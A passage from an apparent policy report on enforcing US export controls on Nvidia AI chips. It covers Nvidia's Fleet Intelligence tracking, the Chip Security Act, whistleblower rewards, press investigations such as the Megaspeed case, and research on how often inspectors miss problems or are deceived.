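Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025, is a free program that customers install on their servers to monitor the health of their chips. It reads data from the server without changing anything and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from these data and from network delays.

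Participation was voluntary at first. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. It gave no start date and did not explain how it would determine a chip's location during an audit. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

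The prospect of getting chips seems persuasive. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the program if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Coverage is still small. Nvidia says that the program monitors more than 100,000 accelerators. If half of the company's quarterly sales of more than $90 billion come from accelerators at $40,000 each, it sells 100,000 in just over a week.

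The chips involved in most of the smuggling cases get the weakest protection. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the generation before those, so for them Nvidia has to trust software on a machine that the customer controls. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies. Flying Tiger, the buyer in the Keelung case, declared that it would run its 130 servers itself, so it might not have counted as one.

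A smuggler can choose not to install Nvidia's program. A list of chips that should be reporting but are not would expose the smuggler. To compile that list, Nvidia would have to link its program to a register that tracks each chip through every resale.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require BIS to make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" to verify that advanced chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Congressional Budget Office (2026), an estimate of the bill's cost, lists on-site audits and legal attestations as possible mechanisms, along with location trackers. The office expects the law to cost the government about $12 million in its first years.

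The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions:

| Provision | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism that was already feasible when the act became law | Within one year |
| Companies must tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, or when there are signs of tampering | BIS must write the rule within one year |
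| The department may require more advanced mechanisms | Up to two years for a study, then up to two more |
| The department may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip | Optional |

The resulting system could be strict or weak. If the department chose hourly signals and kept the optional record, the system would have most of the features of the CNAS register, and some others. The department could instead accept a yearly certificate from a company, which would have done little against the Supermicro scheme, in which executives allegedly had false leases and a friendly auditor. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticizes the act for requiring "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones. The criticism is fair, since advance notice is already one of the main weaknesses of BIS's own checks.

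The sponsors hope that better verification will make exports easier. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee mentions "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Their hope makes sense if officials currently refuse some honest buyers because they cannot distinguish them from dishonest ones.

As of early December 2026, the act was not yet law. The Senate had put it into the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The details could differ from the March text. For example, a version that Representative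 Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a study of possible mechanisms.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

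Audits, certificates and location signals don't switch anything off, so the argument about kill switches, though a good one, mostly doesn't apply to them. A tracker that the law requires and the customer installs is also not secret, and Nvidia has made the Fleet Intelligence program open source, so outsiders can examine what it collects. The remaining risk is that any software that communicates with the outside gives attackers something new to attack.

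The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the act, says that Nvidia staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Fleet Intelligence supports the feasibility of some version of tracking better than Foster's recollection does. "Untested" is still fair, because Nvidia does not seem to have published how often the program gets a chip's location wrong.

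### Who answers the alerts

Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025 and then joined the law firm Akin, expects location tracking to produce many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate. He says in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents and that an agent may handle 30 cases at once. He would rather spend money on paperwork, end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain.

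Dunlap is right that BIS could not investigate every chip that fails to send a signal, since even a tiny error rate would produce many alerts across millions of chips. But the March text gives companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure, so most faults need not reach an agent. A register would also help trace chips through the supply chain, as Dunlap wants. His argument applies mainly to signals that can't be checked against a record.

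The company that sorts the alerts will be tempted to explain them away, as sellers' inspectors allegedly did in Keelung. BIS could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the alerts companies close.

Most alerts would have an ordinary explanation that somebody can check quickly:

| Alert | Likely innocent cause | What somebody should check |
|---|---|---|
| One module stops answering | A hardware fault | The broken module, or the manufacturer's receipt for it |
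| A whole rack stops answering | Repairs or a power cut | The repair log, then the rack itself if it stays silent |
| Every chip at a site answers more slowly | A change in the network | The delay from another landmark |
| A chip answers from an undeclared site | A move that nobody reported | Both sites' records and the number on the chip |
| New servers never answer | The hall is not ready | The boxes, by starting a few machines at random |

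The process has to start with an inspector or trusted technician, who visits the site, reads the chips' electronic serial numbers and confirms that they belong to the servers in those racks. The landmark records how quickly each chip responds from that site. A computer can then check for changes every hour, more often than an inspector could, and someone returns when a change has no good explanation.

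The replica servers in the Supermicro case could not have responded to a location signal, whatever serial numbers were on their stickers. But a legitimate startup's servers can't respond either while they are still in boxes without power, so someone would still have had to visit the warehouse to tell the difference.

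## Reports from employees, journalists and the public

If the prosecutors in the Supermicro case are right, workers had to make, unload and stack thousands of replica servers. Any of them could have told BIS more in one phone call than an officer could learn by walking through the warehouse. Employees see a site every day, while an officer sees it for a few hours, usually on an agreed date.

### Who notices what

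In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) names staff at exporters, server makers, distributors, resellers and data centres as the likely informants. Most of them would know one suspicious fact, which could have an innocent explanation. For example, a forwarder's clerk might receive a new delivery address after the export papers are finished, or a data-centre technician might notice that a tenant has rented racks for six months without starting a server. A bank employee might see money for a Singaporean company's order arrive from Hong Kong, while a distributor that lost the order might know that the rival that won it has nowhere to put the machines.

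People with no connection to a sale can also find a violation by examining the product. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made it. TSMC, which has said it obeys the law, then reported the matter to the US authorities. By then, Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million of the silicon dies that go into such chips, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works.

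Some informants profit from bad news about the companies they accuse. Hindenburg Research, which had bet on a fall in Supermicro's share price, accused the company in 2024 of supplying a distributor in Russia. Supermicro said the report contained false or inaccurate statements. An accusation made with such a motive may still be true, but the motive is a good reason to ask for supporting documents.

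### From a tip to a case

BIS takes tips by telephone and through a form on its website. Suppose a technician in Johor reports that 40 H200 servers left the building at night. An agent can do little with that alone, but if the technician adds the date, the haulier and five serial numbers, the agent can ask the manufacturer who bought those machines. With Malaysian help, the agent can also find out whether the site's electricity demand fell by about 0.4 megawatts that week. If both answers are consistent with the tip, an export control officer can visit the site and check for the five serial numbers.

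Prosecutors need documents or a witness who will testify, because a defence lawyer can't cross-examine an anonymous letter. The haulier's records may let the agent build a case that doesn't depend on the technician, which is also the best way to protect the technician's identity. Until the agent has those records, the agency must keep the tip from the accused company. The UN's overseers failed to do this in the *Essex* case.

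A dismissed employee may file a false report for revenge, or a company may file one to get BIS to hold up a competitor's shipment. With AI chips, honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate falsehoods, because few informants will know whether a shipment needed a licence or had one.

Agencies filter these reports by checking details that a true report would get right and a false one would usually get wrong. Suppose one tip in ten is true, and a true tip passes a given check nine times in ten while a false one passes once in ten. The odds that a tip is true start at 1 to 9. Passing one check multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes them even, and passing a second makes them 9 to 1. The figures are illustrative, but with odds like these, two inexpensive checks can be enough to justify a visit.

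Checks on a report must be independent, so three colleagues who heard the same rumour count as one source. A malicious insider is harder to filter out, because someone who knows the delivery schedule can invent a story that fits the shipping records.

A tip can start a large investigation. According to IAPS, an anonymous tip preceded Singapore's arrests in early 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers.

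### What an informant risks

In the United States, export control law has no whistleblower protection of its own. Employees of listed companies have some protection if they report fraud against shareholders, but a warehouse worker who reports a false export declaration may have to rely on state law. Informants who took part in an export violation can incriminate themselves by reporting it.

**Singapore** does not seem to have a general whistleblower law. But anyone who comes to suspect through their work that property is the proceeds of serious crime must report it to the police, and the law protects them from claims for breach of confidence when they do. This duty could cover a bank employee who suspects that a customer deceived a server supplier. Whether it covers one who suspects only a breach of American rules is less clear, since Singapore says it isn't obliged to enforce them. Knowingly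 giving the police false information is a crime.

**Malaysia's** 2010 Whistleblower Protection Act offers confidentiality, immunity and protection from reprisals to people who report to a Malaysian enforcement agency. It doesn't protect people who go to a newspaper, and presumably doesn't protect those who go to BIS. In 2018, a court sentenced an opposition politician and a former bank clerk to 30 months in prison for exposing bank records in a corruption scandal. The politician won his appeal the next year, but the case could still deter other employees from speaking out.

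China is the most dangerous place to inform. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency without official approval. In 2023, Beijing broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. A technician in Shanghai who sends BIS a list of serial numbers could therefore face an espionage charge. The same year, the authorities detained five Chinese employees of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients.

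Informants have the least protection in the countries where they would see the last leg of a diversion. American rewards and confidentiality rules can only partly make up for this.

### Rewards

The reward programme run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) mostly does not cover export controls, though people sometimes describe it as doing so. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), the proposed rule for the programme, covers four statutes on money laundering, economic sanctions and related matters, but not the export control statute. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that violations of the Commerce Department's export controls are outside the programme's scope.

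BIS has encouraged people to report chip smuggling to FinCEN because smugglers may also launder money or violate sanctions. This gives informants an indirect route to an award, which IAPS thinks could extend to some related export cases. But the Treasury or the Justice Department must first bring a successful action, and a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. An informant with detailed knowledge of a shipment of H100 chips may therefore receive nothing, depending on which charges prosecutors choose. The rule would still let FinCEN pass the tip to BIS and to foreign police (Mayer Brown, 2026).

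Congress is considering the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would have BIS pay informants a share of the fines that result from their reports of export control violations.

| | FinCEN programme | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Money laundering, sanctions, some investment and data rules | Export controls |
| Award | 10 to 30% of the penalties collected | 10 to 30% of the fine collected |
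| Smallest case | Penalties above $1 million | No minimum |
| Anonymity | Allowed; anonymous claimants need a lawyer | Allowed; the department may require a name before it pays |
| Compliance staff and auditors | Must generally wait 120 days before reporting | Generally ineligible, with exceptions |
| Status | Proposed in April 2026; no awards until the rule is final | Passed the Senate on 20 May 2026 |

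The Senate sent the bill to the House, but it does not seem to have become law by early December. It is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The awards could reach tens of millions of dollars. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a claim by the sponsor's office that at least eight smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. For an order the size of Flying Tiger's, about $70 million, the maximum fine would be $140 million and the informant's share would be $14 million to $42 million.

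But BIS would have to collect the money first, and Flying Tiger allegedly could not even pay for the servers. Grunewald, who supports the bill, considers this the bill's most serious problem, because many smuggling cases involve small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia with no American assets. The reward is more attractive to employees of large server makers and distributors, which can pay. The bill also appears to tie awards to fines, so an informant whose tip led only to the seizure of the servers might get nothing.

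The bill's rule on compliance staff matters because these employees often know the most, as the Supermicro case suggests. They could claim an award if they had told a supervisor or the company's legal or compliance chief at least 120 days earlier. They would not have to wait if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. This second exception is more useful, because a server can be running in China long before 120 days have passed.

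The bill would forbid employers to punish informants, and informants who win in court would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. It covers foreigners too, but they would have to sue in an American court, which is of little use to a technician in Johor whose employer has no American business. The department would have to keep informants' identities confidential, except where it must disclose them to a defendant in a public proceeding. It could also share them with foreign police who promise confidentiality, which might worry an informant in Malaysia.

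### How much tips find, and how often they are wrong

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members how their organisations discovered fraud by employees. In its 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than three times as many as internal audits did. Employees supplied about half of the tips. This is good evidence that insiders notice things that auditors miss, but it covers only frauds that somebody discovered. The survey also does not show how often tips are accurate, because it did not count those that led nowhere.

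In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Employees accounted for about 17% and the media for 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where a federal law lets those who expose fraud against the government share in the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain all of the gap. Employees who reported fraud had good reason to want compensation. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their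 job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The SEC's reward programme, the model for the chip bill, has awarded more than $2.2 billion in total, according to Grunewald. Few tips lead to an award, however. In fiscal 2023, the SEC received about 18,400 tips and paid 68 people, roughly one for every 270 tips. In fiscal 2024, it received almost 25,000 tips and paid 47 people, but two individuals had sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Excluding their tips, the SEC paid about one person for every 230.

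This ratio gives a rough idea of how much an agency has to read for each case that leads to an award. It doesn't show that more than 99% of the tips were false, because awards usually come years after the tip, and a correct report earns nothing if the SEC already knew about the matter or the penalties come to $1 million or less.

Reward schemes use simple rules to discourage bad reports. The Senate bill would pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. People who knowingly reported falsehoods would lose their protection from retaliation, and the department could bar anyone who had sent several reports that were not credible. The last rule would have been useful against the SEC's two prolific correspondents, though it might also deter an honest employee whose first reports lacked detail.

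Companies worry that rewards will make employees bypass internal channels, but according to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried those channels first. Grunewald writes that people who staged violations to collect the reward would lose money if they had to pay the fine themselves, and he knows of no case in which someone tricked an employer into a violation for this purpose.

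BIS's capacity seems a bigger problem. The bill would give it 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. At a thousand tips a year, BIS would have to make four such decisions every working day, and it has sometimes failed to open a lead after its own officers found signs of a violation. FinCEN receives about 87 tips a year, according to Debevoise, so BIS might start with a manageable number, but large rewards would attract more.

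### How reporters find servers

Journalists have found smuggled chips through public records that buyers, shippers and lenders create for their own purposes, even though journalists can't subpoena a bank or open a crate.

Chinese universities and state institutes publish procurement notices, which often name the chip, the quantity, the price and the winning seller. In 2024, Reuters read hundreds of them and identified ten buyers that had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The notices did not show when the chips had entered China. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions, which may explain some of the purchases. A notice can also name a chip that the seller never delivers.

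Shipping data are better evidence of movement. Some countries' customs records reach commercial databases that anybody can search for a fee, and India's are among the more detailed. Bloomberg used such records to report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped AI servers to Russia. Grunewald puts the servers' value at about $300 million and the number of H100 chips in them at nearly 9,000, or roughly 1,100 servers. Customs officials ought to notice when a drug company exports that many AI servers. But these databases contain what the exporter declared, so a reporter who searches for servers will miss any declared as adapters.

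Visits and interviews can fill some of the gaps. Reports of three smuggling cases from 2024, involving nearly 10,000 H100 chips in total, relied on procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with the smugglers. Smugglers know how the trade works, but they may exaggerate their success, and readers usually can't check an anonymous smuggler's claims. It is easier to repeat a visit to an address, such as that of the empty offices in Beijing.

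Publication can also hurt an investigation by warning the suspects. Reporters have no duty to wait for the police, and they shouldn't have one, but BIS should expect the suspects to move servers soon after an article names the building.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is a good test of outside reporting because Nvidia gave repeated assurances about it. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. The government therefore did not learn of the company from the press. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month, according to a Commerce and Justice departments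 statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

That June, a Commerce official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, about whether technology declared as bound for Malaysia had gone to China. The Business Times reports that the police were not satisfied with her answers and took her passport.

New York Times reporters then found evidence that the sales block had not worked. *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, Korea JoongAng Daily's summary of their findings, reports that shipments went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, after the block began. The shipping records listed most of the hardware as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The Times showed some of the records to Nvidia, which has not explained why the shipments continued. Nvidia's general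 counsel said only that the "voluntary block remains in place".

Nvidia may have stopped its own sales without making sure that server makers and distributors did the same. Whatever the reason, the company could have found the problem by comparing the block list with a few months of shipping records, as the reporters did from outside.

Although the shipments are strong evidence about Nvidia's controls, they are weak evidence of smuggling because the records show the hardware arriving in Malaysia, its intended destination. Jensen Huang and executives of the Chinese technology company Alibaba toured a Malaysian data centre in late 2025, where Megaspeed's engineers were working with Blackwell chips, according to someone familiar with the visit who spoke to the Times. This suggests that at least some of the chips were in Malaysia. It also raises the question of who was using them, which cannot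 be determined by counting the chips.

Nvidia's assurances relied on counting, and they have weakened. Jensen Huang claimed that the count was complete but later said that some of the inspections had been blocked, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. He also testified to the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China".

Accounts of who ran Megaspeed also conflicted. Nvidia told the Times in late 2025 that Alice Huang was a sales executive, but Jensen Huang's travel schedule from July 2025 called her "Megaspeed chairwoman". A seller that checks its customers' owners and managers should know her role.

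On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts asked why this had taken so long. The inquiry was about two years old, but the department acted about two weeks after heavy press coverage began and after the Treasury secretary had complained publicly. The coverage may have pushed officials to act more than it gave them new information about Megaspeed.

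Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because the department left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that other rules already cover advanced chips wherever TSMC makes them, and that under the listing BIS will normally refuse a licence instead of deciding case by case. This seems right for the most advanced chips.

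The listing means that the government believes the companies pose a significant risk of diversion, not that they have been convicted of a crime. The Justice Department is still conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

### Nearly 400 servers in loan filings

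The most precise reporting came in December, when Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Alice Huang and her family in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, a New York Times investigation. The companies had pledged the servers as collateral for loans. Filings with China's central bank listed the serial numbers but described the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", without mentioning Nvidia. The reporters entered the serial numbers on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, to find out which chips were inside.

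Most of the servers had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow in China. The buyer paid nearly $15 million for the 28 Blackwell servers, or about $535,000 each. The supplier shared an email address with another company, whose telephone number also belonged to two noodle shops and a dumpling restaurant.

Loan filings are unusually good evidence because the lender wants to be able to find its collateral. However, a borrower can pledge machines that do not exist or copy a serial number from a real one. The filings also do not prove when the servers reached China, which matters for the H200 because it became legal to export there under licence in 2026. Gigabyte's warranties for most of its H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, before those licences, but a warranty can start while a machine is still in another country.

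The biggest gap is that Zhao and colleagues do not show that any of the 400 servers passed through Megaspeed. A family connection between two companies does not establish how the servers were shipped. Supermicro said it did no business with the companies that the Times had linked to Alice Huang, but its servers could still have reached them through resellers. Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter and asked the Times for the records.

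Serial numbers make the next step fairly easy. Each manufacturer can look up the first buyer of every machine on the list, and investigators can then ask that buyer where it sent the servers. BIS or the manufacturers could also search the Chinese filings themselves every month for serial numbers of servers sold outside China, without relying on a newspaper, as long as Beijing leaves the filings open to outsiders.

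## How accurate and honest inspectors are

It matters how often inspectors are wrong, because what an inspector saw in a warehouse months earlier is much harder to check than a serial number in a loan filing, which anyone can look up again.

An inspector may wrongly report that a site is in order because they overlooked a problem, because they knew about it and had a reason to keep quiet, or because the operator staged the site for the visit. Prosecutors allege that in the Keelung case some visitors overlooked the lack of space while others hid it. These errors need different remedies, since training won't stop bribery and a staged warehouse can still fool an honest inspector. Nobody seems to have measured these errors for AI servers, but researchers have measured them in airports, factories, fishing fleets and road building.

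### Overlooking what is there

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, as a stand-in for airport screening. When few of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools, about four times the share they missed when tools were common.

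Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested specialists in reading breast X-rays. The specialists missed far more cancers in ordinary clinical work than when they saw the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary in the medical trade press. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which some illegal items almost never appeared.

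| Searchers | How common the target was | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools | In half of the pictures | 7% |
| Volunteers looking for tools | In 1% of the pictures | 30% |
| Breast X-ray specialists | Common | 12% |
| Breast X-ray specialists | Rare, as in normal practice | 30% |
| Players of the airport game | Above 1% | 8% |
| Players of the airport game | Below 0.15% | 73% |

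These percentages don't apply directly to a warehouse inspection. The volunteers made hundreds of quick decisions in a row, while an officer who spends an afternoon at one site has time to look twice. Some of the volunteers' mistakes may also have been slips of the finger. In another experiment, people who could take back their last answer caught many of their own misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

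But the officer's situation is similar in that most visits turn up nothing, even when analysts have picked the buyers as suspicious. A manufacturer's technician who visits ordinary customers would presumably find something even less often, and after 50 clean visits it is easy to assume that the next one will be clean too.

Factory inspection is slower and more like checking servers. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* cites an error rate of 20 to 30% for most inspection tasks, although the figure comes from a review published in 1975. The simplest accept-or-reject tasks can have error rates as low as one in 1,000. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they report defects that don't exist.

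This average combines very different results for different defects. In See's preliminary results from the inspection of rolled foil tabs, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Accuracy probably varies widely for servers too. Almost any inspector would notice an empty rack, but very few could spot a good replica without opening it or switching it on. The 20 to 30% figure is therefore too pessimistic for empty racks and far too optimistic for replicas.

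### Reading serial numbers

The published test closest to checking server labels comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Cognitive Science Evaluation of Safeguards Inspector List Comparison Activities*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues simulated how nuclear inspectors compare the seal numbers on their own list with those on the operator's. Fifteen Sandia employees each compared six pairs of lists, with 36 seals per list. Some seals were missing, some were on the wrong container, and some had two digits swapped.

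The employees got nearly everything right except the swapped digits. They worked fastest when both lists were in the same order, but they also overlooked more of the swaps, probably because they had come to expect a match. So an operator who sorts the servers to match the inspector's list saves time but makes errors more likely. A bar-code scanner would avoid this problem, though it would not catch a copied label.

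The employees also had to report whenever the screen's background changed colour. They noticed only 40 to 60% of the changes, as Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*. About half noticed most of the changes, and the rest noticed few or none. The group was small, nobody was trying to fool them, and a coloured screen is a poor substitute for a building. Still, the result suggests that an inspector absorbed in a list of serial numbers may not notice that the hall has no power cables. One inspector could read the numbers while another looks around.

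### Remedies for missed targets

Hiring inspectors with sharper eyes is unlikely to solve the problem of inaccurate inspections. See and colleagues report that Sandia researchers collected data from more than 1,000 American airport screeners and found no test that explained more than 4% of the variation in how accurately the screeners searched bags.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. The remedy that worked was to plant extra targets and tell the searchers afterwards where those targets were. Among 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls, this improved detection of the real targets and hardly changed the number of false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets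 that resembled the planted ones.

Adding a second searcher has had mixed results in the laboratory. In breast screening, though, planted cases did no better than having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Paying more for some targets than others may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal.

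BIS could test officers cheaply by adding a few serial numbers to their lists that don't belong to any server at the site. If an officer ticks every number, a supervisor knows that the officer did not read the labels, whether out of carelessness or dishonesty. To train officers to recognise replicas, BIS would need to show them some, which it may be able to get from the Supermicro case.

Planted targets don't prepare an inspector for an opponent who adapts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests at American airports, in which government agents tried to get forbidden items past them. The tests covered only about 70 attempts, but they are a better guide than the radiology figure to what a determined diverter could get past an inspector,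 because smugglers, unlike tumours, choose their hiding places.

### Behaviour on the day of the visit

Some of the best evidence about staged behaviour comes from fishing. Many governments put observers on fishing boats to record what the crew catches and what it throws back, but often only on some trips. Since crews have to report their landings from every trip, researchers can compare trips with and without an observer.

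Government economists in New England studied boats that catch cod, haddock and similar fish, comparing trips that the same boat made at around the same time with and without an observer. Boats tended to make shorter trips and land less fish when an observer was aboard. The observed trips were therefore not a fair sample, which is a serious problem if regulators use them to estimate what the whole fleet throws away. The difference doesn't prove that crews broke the rules on the other trips. The regional fishery council responded by aiming for a human observer or cameras on every trip, as far as federal funding allowed.

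Until 2013, medium-sized boats in Alaska's groundfish fishery had to carry an observer on 30% of their fishing days, but the owners could choose the days. The government then took over the choice, partly because it could not trust data from trips that the owners had selected. An export control officer who agrees a date with the buyer has much the same problem, because the buyer helps choose when the inspection happens.

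**Cameras** remove the difference between watched and unwatched trips because they can run on all of them. When New Zealand began installing cameras on fishing boats, its fisheries ministry compared crews' reports from before and after installation on the first 127 boats. Reported dolphin captures rose nearly sevenfold, reported albatross captures and encounters rose 3.5 times, and the reported volume of discarded fish rose by 46%. Crews had presumably seen most of the dolphins before too, and reported more of them once someone could check the footage. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so some of the change may have other causes, but a sevenfold rise is hard to explain by chance alone.

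Human observers can do things that cameras can't, such as turning over a fish to identify it or opening a server in a data centre. People also have to review the footage that cameras record. In British Columbia's hook-and-line fishery, which has had cameras on every trip since 2006, reviewers watch a random tenth of the recorded fishing and compare it with the skipper's log. If the two differ too much, the reviewers watch all of it at the skipper's expense. The same arrangement would suit cameras at a data centre's exits. The operator would log every server and module that leaves, and a reviewer would compare a random tenth of the footage with the log.

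The method of the New England study carries over to AI servers better than its results do. A data centre's electricity meter is the equivalent of the landing report, because it records every day whether or not an inspector is there. If a hall draws eight megawatts on the day of the inspection and one megawatt in the weeks before and after, the operator was probably running machines just for the inspection. However, inspectors of AI servers should probably expect far larger differences than the study found in fishing. A captain who comes home early is making a minor adjustment, while someone with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can afford to build thousands of replicas.

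### Pressure on observers

A fishing observer may spend weeks at sea with people whose income depends on what the observer writes down. In a 2016 US government survey of fishing observers, nearly half said they had been harassed on the job, and many of those had not reported it.

Keith Davis, an experienced American observer who monitored the transfer of tuna between ships in the Pacific, disappeared from a Panamanian-flagged vessel in September 2015. Searchers never found him, nobody has been charged, and it remains unclear whether his disappearance was related to his work.

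It is hard to measure how much intimidation distorts the reports, because a frightened observer may hand in a form with nothing unusual on it. One way to look for this would be to compare different observers' reports from the same boat or data centre.

The risk is lower for an export control officer, who usually leaves the site by evening and can call an embassy. It would be higher for resident inspectors in a proposed AI agreement, and for local staff of a private inspection company, who must keep living in the same town as the people they report. Both groups would need at least a private way to communicate and the right to leave without the operator's permission. Sending inspectors in pairs and rotating them often would also make them harder to befriend or bribe, as Iraq allegedly bribed the oil inspector in the *Essex* case.

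### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much false reporting depends on who chooses and pays the inspector. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm already could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for an inaccurate report.

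Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
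- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
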